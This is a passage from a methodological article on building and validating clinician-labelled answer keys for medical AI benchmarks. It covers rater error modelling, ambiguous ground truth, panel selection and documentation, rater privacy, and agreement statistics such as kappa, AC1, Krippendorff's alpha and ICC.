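| A unanimous verdict of three is wrong | 0.5% | 12% |

The last row is the most worrying. When errors are independent, a unanimous panel is almost always right. When some cases mislead everyone, about one unanimous verdict in eight or nine is wrong, and the votes cannot be used to tell which. An adjudicator who sees only disputed cases will not catch these errors. Even if the adjudicator settled every dispute correctly, the key in this example would be only 90% accurate. The team should also send a random sample of unanimous cases to an outside expert. It can also recruit raters who trained in different places, who are less likely to share the same wrong rule.

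### Estimating each rater's errors

A plain vote gives every rater the same weight, though some are more careful than others and some lean consistently in one direction. In 1979 A. P. Dawid and A. M. Skene published a method for estimating each rater's error rates from the pattern of votes, without knowing the true answers. A rater who often disagrees when the others agree with each other is probably making more mistakes.

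For each rater, the method builds a table known as a confusion matrix. It holds the probability that the rater gives each label when the true answer is, say, "emergency", and the same for every other true answer. The calculation then runs in a loop:

1. Start with provisional answers, for instance from a majority vote.
2. Treat those answers as true, and estimate how common each answer is and how often each rater gives each label.
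3. Use these estimates to recalculate how probable each answer is for each case.
4. Repeat the second and third steps with the new probabilities until the numbers stop changing.

The formula for recalculating a case, which *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) sets out among other methods, multiplies the frequency of an answer by the chance of each vote if that answer were true:

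P(answer *k*) ∝ (frequency of *k*) × (chance of rater 1's vote if *k* is true) × (chance of rater 2's vote if *k* is true) × …

Suppose the loop has converged on these estimates for a set of triage cases. Thirty per cent of the cases are emergencies. Dr A correctly labels 95% of emergencies and 95% of non-emergencies. Drs B and C each correctly label only 60% of emergencies but 90% of non-emergencies. In one case, A votes "emergency" and B and C vote "not an emergency".

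- Emergency: 0.30 × 0.95 × 0.40 × 0.40 = 0.0456
- Not an emergency: 0.70 × 0.05 × 0.90 × 0.90 = 0.0284

The probability of an emergency is 0.0456 / (0.0456 + 0.0284), or about 62%. A majority vote would have labelled the case safe, but this method labels it an emergency, as A did, because B and C often miss emergencies and A seldom raises a false alarm. According to *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research*, the method does better than majority voting when raters have different error patterns, as these three do.

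Like a vote, the method cannot detect errors that all the raters share. It assumes that raters err independently given the true answer, so if all three are misled by the same case, their agreement counts as evidence that they are reliable. One remedy is to include some answers that do not depend on the votes. *VGGSounder* (2025), an audio-visual benchmark, fixes the labels of a trusted subset in advance and uses them to estimate the raters' errors. A medical team could do the same with cases where a definitive test has established the answer.

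This approach also assumes that errors depend only on the true answer and not on the individual case, although one melanoma can be obvious and another nearly invisible. *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (2026) uses the approach to simulate nine dermatologists per image and acknowledges that it simplifies how real dermatologists vary. An extension called GLAD gives each rater an ability score *a* and each case an ease score *b*, and sets the chance of a correct label at 1 / (1 + e^(−*ab*)). *CleanPatrick* (2025), a benchmark for finding faulty images in a dermatology collection, used GLAD to combine 496,377 yes-or-no votes from 933 medical crowd workers, one of whom contributed 15,630.

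Most clinical benchmarks have too few votes to estimate each rater's error rates precisely. If three clinicians each label 100 cases with five possible answers, each clinician's confusion matrix has 20 separate probabilities to estimate from only 100 votes. For a panel that small, adjudication is usually a better use of effort, and the estimates are mainly useful for flagging raters whose answers need a closer look.

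### When no single answer is right

In the arithmetic so far, we have assumed that a right answer exists and that raters sometimes miss it. In *Evaluating AI systems under uncertain ground truth*, Stutz, Cemgil and colleagues (2023) distinguish annotation uncertainty from inherent uncertainty. Annotation uncertainty comes from the raters, who may be inexperienced, careless or confused by the instructions. A case has inherent uncertainty when it doesn't contain enough information for anyone to decide. More raters and better training reduce annotation uncertainty, but neither they nor adjudication can supply information missing from a photograph.

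The study used skin photographs taken with ordinary cameras, and AI image classifiers had to choose among 419 conditions. Several dermatologists had listed possible diagnoses for each case in order of likelihood, sometimes with ties. The usual way to turn such lists into one label is to give a diagnosis one point for each first place, half a point for each second place and a third of a point for each third place. The diagnosis with the most points becomes the reference answer.

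One of their examples shows how much this can hide. Six dermatologists looked at the same lesion. If tied diagnoses share a rank, haemangioma, a harmless growth of blood vessels, gets 3.5 points and melanoma, a dangerous cancer, gets 3.33. The benchmark would record haemangioma as the correct answer, even though five of the six dermatologists had listed melanoma as a possibility and only four had listed haemangioma.

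Stutz and colleagues replaced the single total with a statistical model that generates many sets of probabilities for the possible diagnoses, all compatible with the dermatologists' lists. The less one trusts the dermatologists, the more widely these sets vary. If the same diagnosis is the most probable in 700 of 1,000 sets, the certainty of that label is 70%. They scored a classifier by the share of sets in which its three suggestions included the most probable diagnosis. For the lesion above, a classifier whose suggestions left out melanoma scored 70%, and one that named both melanoma and haemangioma scored 100%. With a different statistical model, the scores were 52% and 99%.

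The top diagnosis was substantially uncertain in at least a quarter of the cases in the data set. At a medium level of trust in the dermatologists, a classifier's accuracy could vary by up to four percentage points depending on which compatible set of answers the researchers used. The classifiers' ranking also changed when the score included second and third diagnoses. In an informal exercise, two dermatologists discussed some of the least certain cases and attributed most of the disagreement to missing information or inconclusive images, and only a little to mistakes. The statistical model cannot separate the two kinds of uncertainty. Nobody knows the correct level of trust, so the researchers reported results for a range of levels.

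In a companion paper, *Conformal Prediction Under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (2023), Stutz and colleagues examined a method that lists enough possible diagnoses to include the right one at a chosen rate. They set the rate at 72% and tuned the method on labels decided by vote. When they checked the lists against what the experts had written, the method fell short of that rate by 10% on average. Voting makes cases look more certain than the experts found them, so the lists were too short.

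A benchmark builder has three practical ways to deal with such cases.

The simplest way to handle a question with more than one good answer is to accept a set of them. If two antibiotics are equally good, the key lists both. This suits treatment questions, where several plans may be sound. However, the panel has to agree on the limits of the set, or it will grow until almost any answer passes.

Another option is to store the distribution of opinions. If six of ten doctors chose haemangioma and four chose melanoma, a model could earn 0.6 for the former and 0.4 for the latter. This is fairer than all-or-nothing scoring, but a model still scores higher by naming the harmless haemangioma and never mentioning melanoma. For a lesion like this one, it may be safer to ask what the patient should do next, since both groups of doctors might want a biopsy. But grouping the answers does not always remove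 the doubt. When Stutz and colleagues sorted the 419 conditions into low, medium and high risk, many cases still had evidence for more than one level.

Individual clinicians' opinions are useful to store even when the final key has one answer per case. *Closing the AI generalization gap by adjusting for dermatology condition distribution differences* (2024) used the votes of three dermatologists to grade difficulty. A case was easy if all three agreed on the diagnosis, medium if two did and hard if none did. If benchmark builders report scores by difficulty level, readers can see whether a model's lead comes from cases on which clinicians agreed.

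The third way is to allow "cannot be determined" as an answer. The same dermatology study instead excluded 12 cases that the panel could not diagnose from the images or that involved unsupported conditions. This makes the answer key cleaner, but it removes some of the patients for whom a good model should output "cannot be determined".

The label "indeterminate" needs a precise meaning. *BV score differentiates viral from bacterial-viral co-infection in adenovirus PCR positive children*, a study of another infection test, applied it to the reference if most of the experts chose it or if no label won a majority. These are different situations for a benchmark. When most experts find that the record does not settle the question, the correct response is to request more information. But when one expert is sure the infection is bacterial, another is sure it is viral and a third is undecided, their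 disagreement does not establish that the question is unanswerable. Such cases should go to adjudication before anyone scores a model on them.

### How NOHARM rates possible actions

Wu and colleagues asked specialists to judge each action a doctor might take in a case, rather than set a single right answer, so that a model could combine acceptable actions in different ways.

The research team began with 4,356 electronic consultations. Three physicians reviewed a random sample and picked 149 candidates with enough detail and clinical significance. The final benchmark has 100 cases, ten from each of ten specialties. To build the list of actions, the team prompted eight language models for both good and bad recommendations for each case. This produced 17,278 suggestions, such as ordering a urine test or starting a named antibiotic for five days. A physician merged the duplicates with the help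 of two models, which left 4,249 actions, and physicians checked that each was medically plausible.

Three board-certified physicians, at least two of them specialists, then rated every action in a case without seeing one another's ratings. Their 1-to-9 scale combines the RAND/UCLA Appropriateness Method, an established way for panels to weigh benefits against harms, with the World Health Organization's definitions of harm.

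| Rating | Meaning | Possible harm |
|---|---|---|
| 9, 8, 7 | The doctor should take this action | Severe, moderate or mild harm from leaving it out |
| 6, 5, 4 | Uncertain | No harm level |
| 3, 2, 1 | The doctor should not take this action | Mild, moderate or severe harm from doing it |

The middle band lets the panel mark a test as optional instead of having to call it right or wrong. Raters could also mark two actions as equivalent, such as two suitable antibiotics, or note that one action depended on another.

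An action counted as severe only if all three physicians rated it severe. Otherwise it dropped one level. This rule has a large effect on the scores, because a severe error carries a weight of 24, a moderate one 8 and a mild one 1. If two physicians rate an action 9 and the third rates it 8, a model that omits the action loses a third as much as it would if all three had rated it 9. Requiring unanimity prevents one unusually anxious rater from creating severe errors, but it also lets one relaxed rater remove them.

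For 95.5% of the appropriate and inappropriate actions, the three ratings were within two points of each other. That range can include ratings of 7, 8 and 9, which stand for mild, moderate and severe harm, so the figure shows that the physicians agreed more on what to do than on how much it mattered. Most of the ratings came from specialists used to academic medical centres, and a panel from small rural hospitals might well rate different actions as uncertain.

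Using models to write the options is less likely to anchor the raters than showing them a single draft answer, because they saw good and bad suggestions side by side. However, if none of the eight models proposed a valuable action, the physicians may never have seen it, in which case a newer model that recommends it gets no credit.

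## Choosing the clinicians and documenting who they are

Two panels that follow the same voting procedure could still produce different answer keys if one consisted of rural family doctors and the other of university specialists. A benchmark builder therefore has to decide whose judgement the key should represent, recruit suitable clinicians, and record enough about them for outsiders to assess the choice.

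### Matching raters to the judgement

The simplest way to choose reviewers is to ask who makes the decision in ordinary practice. Emergency physicians, family doctors and telephone triage nurses decide how soon the woman on warfarin needs to see a doctor. Specialists in stroke or blood clotting decide when she can safely restart warfarin after a bleed. People without medical training, ideally including some who take warfarin, should judge whether she would understand the reply and act on it.

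Specialists also differ in what they look for first. In *首次大模型医学诊断能力测评在京完成 结论显示* (2026), a Beijing Daily report on a large test of AI models, the radiologist Li Jian gives the example of chest pain. A cardiologist first checks for coronary disease, a lung specialist thinks of a clot in the lungs, and an emergency doctor immediately does an ECG to rule out a heart attack. Each approach makes sense within its own field, but a panel of only cardiologists might mark a model down for starting with the lungs.

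One solution is to give raters only cases from their own field. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026), physicians compared answers from four AI systems to questions in their own specialty. The study has 620 questions across 30 specialties, or about 21 each, so it supports stronger conclusions about the systems overall than about their performance in any one field.

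A panel that covers many fields can have few clinicians in each. For *A Novel Evaluation Benchmark for Medical LLMs* (2025), 32 specialist physicians wrote and reviewed 2,069 questions across 26 hospital departments. If each physician belongs to one department and every department is represented, at least 20 of the 26 have only one physician. No one else on the panel shares that physician's specialty, so reviewers may miss the physician's errors.

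The most senior doctor available is not always the best choice. A consultant may be the right judge of a rare complication but may not have taken a routine call about a bumped head for years, while a resident takes several a week.

A clinician's country matters most when the right answer depends on the local health system. Zheng and colleagues gave the physicians who wrote the ClinConsensus rubrics a reference list of 73 general criteria, under which a good reply follows Chinese guidelines over foreign ones, avoids drugs that China's regulator has not approved, and directs patients to the right level of hospital. A physician in Toronto could judge the diagnosis in such a case but probably not the referral. Raters should also read the case in its original language, because a translator may resolve an ambiguity that the model had to deal with.

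### Who rates in published studies

Yang, Ko and Woo (2026), in *The Reliability of Human Evaluation of Large Language Models in Health Care*, reviewed 71 studies in which people scored language models' answers to health questions. The review appeared in August 2026 and covers studies published up to July 2025. Adding up its counts for clinical and public health studies gives this picture:

| Raters | 1–2 raters | 3–5 raters | 6 or more | Studies |
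|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians from one specialty | 20 | 17 | 14 | 51 |
| Clinicians from several specialties | 0 | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Clinicians and non-clinicians | 1 | 3 | 5 | 9 |
| Non-clinicians only | 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| Specialty or make-up of panel not reported | – | – | – | 3 |

Most panels had five members or fewer, and 20 studies relied on one or two clinicians from a single specialty. A single specialty can be right for a narrow topic. In *Evaluation of large Language models on pediatric asthma*, three board-certified specialists in children's lung disease scored the answers. Each had more than ten years' experience, did not know which model had written which answer, and had not helped write the questions. These few details let a reader judge whether the panel suited the task.

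Raters were less well suited to questions about clarity. Yang and colleagues point out that some studies asked clinicians to judge how comprehensible or empathetic an answer was. In their lists, 20 of the 27 studies that scored comprehensibility used only clinicians, five included at least some non-clinicians, and two did not report their panel clearly. Doctors can say whether an explanation is correct, but they are badly placed to notice when a patient doesn't understand a term like "anticoagulant", because they have known it for years.

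When a study has only one or two raters, its conclusion can depend on who they are. In *Large Language Models in Perioperative Antithrombotic Management*, two evaluators independently judged whether four models' advice on managing blood thinners around surgery was fit for clinical use.

| Model | Evaluator 1 approved | Evaluator 2 approved |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 25% | 20% |
| Claude | 52% | 54% |
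| DeepSeek | 46% | 59% |
| Qwen | 45% | 52% |

Both evaluators rated ChatGPT lowest, but one rated Claude highest and the other DeepSeek. After correction for multiple comparisons, the only statistically significant difference in the first evaluator's ratings was between ChatGPT and Claude. The second evaluator rated ChatGPT significantly lower than each of the other three models.

Comparing how specialties score answers requires several raters from each. *Quality of AI-generated exercise awareness messages for older adults* used one geriatrician and one sports physician, whose average scores for each model were within 0.07 points of each other on a five-point scale. The study's measure of agreement, on which 1 is perfect, was 0.668, but its 95% interval runs from −0.074 to 0.790, so the data are compatible with anything from no agreement to good agreement. Even if the two had clearly disagreed,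 the study could not have shown whether the cause was their specialties or other differences between them.

### A record for each rater

Existing documentation standards cover part of what a benchmark should record. Bender and Friedman (2018), in *Data Statements for Natural Language Processing*, ask publishers of language data to describe the people who labelled it, including their age, native language and relevant training. *Datasheets for Datasets*, which Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues first released in 2018, adds questions about who funded a dataset, who collected it and how much the collectors were paid. The STANDING Together recommendations (2024), an international consensus on health datasets, focus on which patient groups the data include, which are missing, and what bias may result. These questions also apply to raters, because leaving a group out of the panel can bias the answer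 key.

The record below describes a fictional rater on the warfarin triage benchmark. The team should fill in a record for each rater before the first vote and add the cases as the work proceeds.

| Entry | Example | What it lets a reader infer |
|---|---|---|
| Profession and licence | Physician; team checked the licence | Whether the rater may make this decision in practice |
| Specialty | Emergency medicine | Whether each case fell within the rater's field |
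| Years in practice and grade | 11 years; consultant | Whether junior and senior raters judge differently |
| Country, workplace, language | Ireland; small public hospital; English | Which health systems the answers are likely to suit |
| Recruitment | Answered a professional society's email | Which kinds of doctor the panel may over-represent |
| Pay | €90 an hour | Whether raters had a reason to hurry, as with a fee per case |
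| Training for the task | One-hour session and 20 pilot cases | Whether disagreement could come from unfamiliar instructions |
| Ties to the developer | No money or shares; uses ChatGPT weekly | Whether the rater had a stake in the result or might recognise a model's style |
| Cases rated | Cases 1–60, with first votes and time spent | How much of the key depends on this person, and how consistent they are |

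None of these entries proves that a rater is good at the task. Experienced clinicians can have outdated habits, and the best check on accuracy is still to test raters on a few cases with known answers. Readers can use the record to assess whether the panel could plausibly make the judgement and to test for differences between groups.

A record of how clinicians were recruited can change how readers interpret a result. In *Assessment of Physician Preferences for Large Language Model–Generated Responses Across Geographic Regions*, Brooks, Blankson and colleagues (2026) asked 52 physicians to rank answers to patients' questions from an online forum. The answers came from two AI models and from verified physicians on the forum. The team recruited through professional networks, did not pay participants and stated in the invitation that the study compared AI with doctors. Physicians who are curious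 about AI may have been more willing to accept. The team also asked about specialty, and 23 of the 52 were surgeons or anaesthetists, who may not be the obvious judges of general questions from the public.

Information about pay is often harder to find. Zheng and colleagues estimate that ClinConsensus cost about 1.6 million yuan to build, and that each case took a physician 8 to 16 hours to write and another two to four to check. For 2,500 cases, that comes to between 34,600 and 39,600 hours, or about 40 to 46 yuan an hour if all the money went to physicians. Both the cost and the hours are approximate, so the true rate could be quite different. If the paper had stated the rate, readers would not have to estimate it and could judge whether the physicians had reason to hurry.

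In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, physicians compared pairs of answers on five qualities, including accuracy and the quality of the sources. The median rating took 127 seconds. Because the researchers had recorded the times, they could exclude 18 ratings that took under ten seconds. They adapted the questions from queries that users had put to OpenEvidence, one of the four systems compared. The physicians did not know which system had written which answer, but anyone who used OpenEvidence daily might have recognised its style. Recording which tools each rater normally uses would let readers compare the ratings of regular OpenEvidence users with those of other raters.

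### What a missing specialty cost

Matching every case to a specialist is expensive, so benchmark builders would like to know whether physicians agree more within their own specialty. Borgohain and Mariathas studied this question using HealthBench's public data, which contain 60,896 judgements from 186 physicians. They had to infer the specialties because the data identify each physician only by an anonymous code.

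A language model assigned a specialty to every case. For each judgement, the physician's own specialty was then assumed to be the most frequent one among their other cases. On average, this specialty accounted for only about 42% of a physician's cases. The guess could easily be wrong, since family medicine and internal medicine together made up 41% of the conversations, and a cardiologist who had received mostly general questions would count as a family doctor.

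The analysis found no difference between judgements inside and outside the inferred specialty (p = 0.40). Borgohain and Mariathas call the test underpowered, meaning that it could easily miss a real effect, so they do not conclude that specialty is irrelevant.

Wrong guesses hide a difference by mixing the two groups. Suppose physicians really disagree on 18% of cases in their own specialty and 24% of all others, but only 40% of the cases labelled "own specialty" truly belong there. The disagreement in that group would be:

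(0.40 × 18%) + (0.60 × 24%) = 21.6%

A true gap of six points would appear as 2.4 points at most, and less if any own-specialty cases were wrongly placed in the other group. OpenAI presumably knows its physicians' specialties, and adding them as a column in the public data might have settled the question. Without that column, builders still do not know whether paying for a closer match between physician and case would make their answer keys more consistent.

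### Comparing one panel with another

ClinConsensus offers a rare comparison of two panels on identical material. One panel had 90 physicians (80 residents and 10 attending physicians, who rank above residents), and the other had 45 (39 attending physicians and 6 of higher rank). Each panel decided whether replies from 11 models to 250 cases met each of 30 criteria, giving 82,500 matched decisions per panel.

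Zheng and colleagues measured agreement with macro-F1, which gives equal weight to "met" and "not met". It is 1 when two sets of decisions are identical and would be about 0.5 here if both groups had tossed coins. It averaged 0.772, ranging from 0.706 for replies by Kimi K2.5 to 0.837 for those by DeepSeek V3.2. Since the groups marked 51.0% and 54.3% of the criteria as met, this average means they disagreed on roughly 23% of the decisions.

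Seniority can't account for all of this disagreement. HealthBench's physicians disagreed about as often without any such division by rank, although their cases and criteria were different. The two Chinese groups were also almost equally lenient overall. They worked in separate workstreams, and the staffing varied by model. For GPT-5.2, eight annotators came from the mostly resident group and 21 from the other. Differences in how each group organised its work could therefore be mistaken for differences in seniority.

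Much of the disagreement was over borderline replies, which were broadly plausible but only implied a follow-up plan or when to seek emergency care. A clear instruction on whether an implied warning counts might improve agreement more than replacing residents with senior doctors.

To isolate the effect of seniority on disagreement, a benchmark builder could randomly assign two residents and two attending physicians to each reply, all under the same instructions. If two residents disagree on 20% of decisions, two attending physicians on 20%, and a resident and an attending physician on 23%, then the difference in seniority adds about three percentage points of disagreement.

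The test described by Li Jian had a larger and more varied panel. Beijing Friendship Hospital and its partners asked more than 400 practising doctors to score five models' advice on real cases from seven departments. The doctors did not know which model had given the advice. According to 北京日报, ratings differed between senior and younger doctors and between doctors from different regions, but the newspaper gives no figures. The differences could be large enough to change which model came first, or they could be slight, since a panel of that size can detect small differences. The result is a good reason to record doctors' seniority and region, but not to prefer one age group or region.

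Even well-documented groups of physicians can be too small to compare. Brooks and colleagues split their 52 physicians by region and report that Meta AI's answers ranked slightly above GPT-4's in Europe, but the European group was one physician who ranked the answers to three questions. Only the North American group, with 25 physicians, and perhaps the African one, with 13, were large enough for even a rough comparison. A builder who plans to compare regions needs to set a minimum number of raters for each before recruiting.

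### Protecting the raters' privacy

A more complete record makes it easier to work out who a rater is. HealthBench's 262 physicians span 60 countries and 26 specialties, which allow 1,560 combinations, so publishing each physician's country and specialty would single out many of them even without their names. Anyone who knew a colleague had taken part could then look up that person's votes, including the mistakes. Some doctors would therefore refuse to join, and others might vote for the safest answer instead of the one they believed.

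Complete anonymity protects respondents, but it also makes it hard to confirm afterwards that a particular answer came from a licensed physician. Brooks and colleagues faced this problem because they collected no identifying information and let participants forward the survey to colleagues. A team can avoid it by checking licences at recruitment, replacing each name with a code, and storing the list that links names to codes separately.

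Zheng and colleagues publish ranks, qualifications and workloads for each group of case authors but withhold the physicians' identities. For example, they report that 100 attending physicians from large hospitals wrote about 1,800 of the 2,500 cases. These totals describe the panel well, but readers can't tell from them whether a particular kind of doctor voted differently.

Each vote needs a code that links it to at least a coarse description of the rater, such as "emergency medicine, Western Europe, over ten years". The team can merge categories until every description fits at least five people. It should keep the most detail in the categories that matter most for the benchmark, which for triage probably means specialty rather than country.

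If even coarse descriptions would reveal too much, the team can release the detailed record only to researchers who sign an agreement not to identify anyone. Zheng and colleagues share their full set of reference answers under a data-use agreement, and a team could share rater records the same way. Alternatively, the benchmark's owner can run an outside researcher's analysis on the private record and publish the result. OpenAI could answer the question about specialties this way without releasing any physician's details, though readers would have to trust that it ran the analysis correctly.

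Financial ties deserve less protection than the other entries because they bear directly on whether to believe the result. A team can still report them without names. For example, it can state that four of 30 raters had worked for the developer and give the scores with and without their votes. Permission for any of this is hard to get after the work is done, so the team should list every entry in the record on the consent form, along with who will see the record.

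## Measuring how far clinicians agree

Once the raters have voted, the team can measure how often they agreed. Suppose two doctors each read the same 100 chatbot replies to patients and mark every reply as acceptable or unacceptable. If they give the same verdict on 90 of them, their percentage agreement is 90%. Some of that agreement is due to chance, because two doctors who tossed coins instead of reading would still agree on about half of the replies.

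Cohen's kappa, the best-known agreement statistic for two raters, subtracts the luck:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often the doctors would agree if each kept their usual acceptance rate but accepted replies at random. If both accept half of the replies, chance agreement is (0.5 × 0.5) + (0.5 × 0.5) = 0.5, and 90% observed agreement gives a kappa of (0.9 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.80. Kappa is 1 when the doctors agree perfectly, 0 when they agree as often as expected by chance, and negative when they agree less often than that.

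### How 90% agreement can give a kappa below zero

Now suppose the chatbot is good and the two doctors accept nearly all its replies. They both accept 90 and disagree on the other ten, with each doctor accepting five that the other rejects.

| | Doctor B accepts | Doctor B rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **Doctor A accepts** | 90 | 5 |
| **Doctor A rejects** | 5 | 0 |

Each doctor accepts 95 of the 100 replies, so the agreement expected by chance is 0.95² + 0.05² = 0.905. The doctors agree on 90% of the replies, so kappa is (0.90 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905), or about −0.05, which means they agree slightly less often than expected by chance.

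*High Agreement and High Prevalence* (Zec, Soriani and colleagues, 2017) describes this as a paradox of kappa. It looks less strange given that ten replies drew a rejection from one doctor and none drew a rejection from both. If the team wants to find dangerous replies, the near-zero kappa matters, because these doctors give it no consistent guidance. If the team only wants to know what share of replies is acceptable, the low kappa matters much less, because both doctors put that share at 95%.

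Gwet's AC1 uses the same formula as kappa but estimates chance agreement differently. For yes-or-no verdicts, AC1's estimate is 2 × *q* × (1 − *q*), where *q* is the average acceptance rate. Here that is 2 × 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.095, so AC1 is (0.90 − 0.095) / (1 − 0.095), or about 0.89. As verdicts become more lopsided, kappa's estimate of chance agreement rises towards 1, while AC1's falls towards 0.

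AC1 has the opposite weakness to kappa: it can be high even when doctors agree only by chance. If two doctors each accepted a random 95% of the replies without reading any, they would agree on about 90.5% of them, and AC1 would be about 0.90, slightly higher than the AC1 for the two doctors who did read the replies.

The next table compares the lopsided example with one in which the doctors both accept 45 replies, both reject 45 and again disagree on ten.

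| Statistic | 90 accepted by both, 0 rejected by both | 45 accepted by both, 45 rejected by both |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage agreement | 90% | 90% |
| Cohen's kappa | −0.05 | 0.80 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.89 | 0.80 |
| Randolph's kappa | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Macro-F1 | 0.47 | 0.90 |

Randolph's kappa sets chance agreement at one divided by the number of categories, however the raters vote. *CQA-Eval* (2025), a study of how to evaluate long clinical answers, prefers it for expert raters. Zheng and colleagues compared their two panels using macro-F1, which scores each verdict separately and averages the scores. Each score is double the number of times both panels gave that verdict, divided by that doubled figure plus the number of splits. With 90 shared acceptances, no shared rejections and 10 splits, the score is 180 / 190 = 0.95 for acceptances and 0 / 10 = 0 for rejections, so macro-F1 is 0.47.

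Readers could conclude that the doctors were almost interchangeable if they saw only the AC1 of 0.89, or that their verdicts were worthless if they saw only the kappa. Geijer, Båth and Wessman (2025), in *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies*, suggest reporting two or more statistics, which should lead to the same conclusion. When they don't, readers can usually see why from the four counts, which take up very little space in a paper.

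Real ratings show the same effect. *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026) had physicians judge whether models' answers were correct. The physicians agreed with each other on 89.1% of the answers from Gemma 3 4B, a small model that was right only 13.6% of the time, and on 82.9% of those from the larger Gemma 3 27B. Kappa, however, was slightly lower for the small model, at 0.62 against 0.66. In *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1*, which covers diagnoses of personality disorder, the choice of statistic changes which pair of raters appears to agree more. For schizoid personality disorder, one pair had a kappa of 0.600 and an AC1 of 0.840, while another had a kappa of 0.737 and an AC1 of 0.820.

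Many papers label kappa values using a scale that Landis and Koch published in 1977, in which 0.41 to 0.60 is "moderate" and 0.61 to 0.80 is "substantial". *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* notes that Landis and Koch acknowledged the limits were arbitrary. Geijer and colleagues add that the labels don't suit AC1 and that kappas from different studies can't be reliably compared, because kappa depends heavily on how common each verdict is.

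### Choosing a statistic for the data

Cohen's kappa covers two raters, and many benchmarks have more, or use scores instead of verdicts.

| Data | Suitable statistic |
|---|---|
| Unordered labels, two raters | Cohen's kappa |
| Unordered labels, several raters, the same number for every case | Fleiss' kappa |
| Any kind of label or score, several raters, some votes missing | Krippendorff's alpha |
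| Ordered scores such as 1 to 5, two raters | Weighted kappa, which penalises large gaps more than small ones |
| Numerical scores, ideally from three or more raters on at least 30 cases | Intraclass correlation |
| Labels of which nearly all are the same | Gwet's AC1 beside kappa, with the counts |

Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to more than two raters. It averages the share of rater pairs that agree on each case across all cases, then corrects for chance based on how often the whole panel used each label. It ignores the order of the labels, so on a five-point scale, a disagreement between 4 and 5 counts as much as one between 1 and 5.

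Krippendorff's alpha works with disagreement instead:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

Krippendorff's alpha lets the team decide how much each kind of disagreement counts. With squared differences, ratings of 4 and 5 count as a disagreement of 1, and ratings of 1 and 5 count as 16. Alpha also works with missing ratings, which is useful when clinicians each rate a different part of the set. For unordered labels, *Measuring inter-rater reliability for nominal data* (Zapf, Castell and colleagues, 2016) describes alpha and Fleiss' kappa as the most flexible measures.

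In *MedTutor*, Jang, Shangguan and colleagues (2026) used alpha to measure agreement between two radiologists who had scored teaching material written by language models. Alpha was 0.66 for one model's textbook summaries but 0.05 for the quality of multiple-choice questions. Jang and colleagues suggest that the raters needed more detailed guidelines for the questions, which is plausible, since two radiologists can easily disagree about what makes a good exam question.

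But alpha can also be low because the ratings hardly vary. In *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026), four raters scored how far AI models recognised a user's worsening delusions, day by day. Alpha was 0.76 overall and 0.84 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, but it fell below zero for four models that stayed at the lowest stage throughout, even though the raters agreed most on those models. Their scores varied so little that the disagreement expected by chance was close to zero, and even a few stray ratings exceeded it.

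The intraclass correlation, or ICC, is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the answers:

ICC = variance between answers / (variance between answers + variance between raters + leftover variance)

A team has to choose between several versions of the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC), and the choice can greatly affect the result. Suppose one doctor scores four replies 5, 4, 3 and 2, and a stricter colleague scores them 4, 3, 2 and 1. Their percentage agreement is zero because they score every reply differently, yet they rank the replies identically. An ICC for consistency ignores the constant gap and equals 1, while an ICC for absolute agreement counts the gap as error and comes to 0.77. Consistency is enough if the team only wants to rank replies. If the team sets a pass mark, it needs absolute agreement, because with a pass mark of 4 the first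 doctor would pass two replies and the second only one.

The delusions study had a milder case of this. One rater's scores averaged 2.47, against 2.09 to 2.21 for the other three. The team used the median of the four scores, so one unusual rater had little influence on the result.

Geijer and colleagues say a paper should also state whether the same raters scored everything, whether they represent a wider population of raters, and whether the ICC describes one rater or the average of several. *Quality, Readability, Understandability, and Actionability of AI Chatbots' Responses*, a study of 132 answers to dental patients, gives the ICC both for a single evaluator and for the average of its three evaluators, two figures that can differ widely.

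### Why averaging helps

The Spearman-Brown formula predicts how reliable an average will be. If a single rater's scores have reliability *r*, the average of *k* raters has reliability:

*k* × *r* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*)

If a single rater's scores have a reliability of 0.15, the average of three raters' scores has a reliability of 0.45 / 1.30, or about 0.35, and the average of twelve has a reliability of 1.80 / 2.65, or about 0.68. Averaging raises reliability because the raters' separate errors partly cancel out, while the real differences between answers remain.

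| Raters averaged | Single-rater reliability 0.15 | Single-rater reliability 0.40 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 0.35 | 0.67 |
| 5 | 0.47 | 0.77 |
| 12 | 0.68 | 0.89 |
| 23 | 0.80 | 0.94 |

Five raters with a single-rater reliability of 0.40 are together nearly as reliable as 23 raters with a single-rater reliability of 0.15, so a team should probably spend money on better instructions before it pays for more doctors.

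*From Compound Figures to Medical Multi-image Reasoning* (2025) has results close to these predictions. When its five human raters scored the clarity of answers, their alpha was only 0.22, but the reliability of their average score was 0.62. When they scored completeness, the figures were 0.37 and 0.76. Averaged scores aren't always this reliable. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), their reliability was just 0.49 for the clinicians and 0.50 for a panel of laypeople.

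The Spearman-Brown formula assumes that raters are interchangeable and make independent errors. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) drops the first assumption by simulating raters who keep their habits from one item to the next. The best number of raters per item then rose from 40 to 100 for a set of chatbot safety ratings, under one measure of error, and from 9 to 20 for ratings of toxic language. Neither set is medical, and few medical teams could pay for 20 clinicians per case, but these increases are a reason to treat the Spearman-Brown figure as optimistic.

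Averaging over many answers also helps, so a ranking of systems can be stable even when ratings of single answers are noisy. Suppose system A's replies are 0.3 points better than system B's on a four-point scale, and a single rating is typically off by 0.8 points. If one doctor rates one reply from each system, A scores higher only about 60% of the time. With 100 replies from each system and three independent ratings of each reply, the typical error in the difference between the two averages falls to about 0.07 points, and A will almost certainly score higher.

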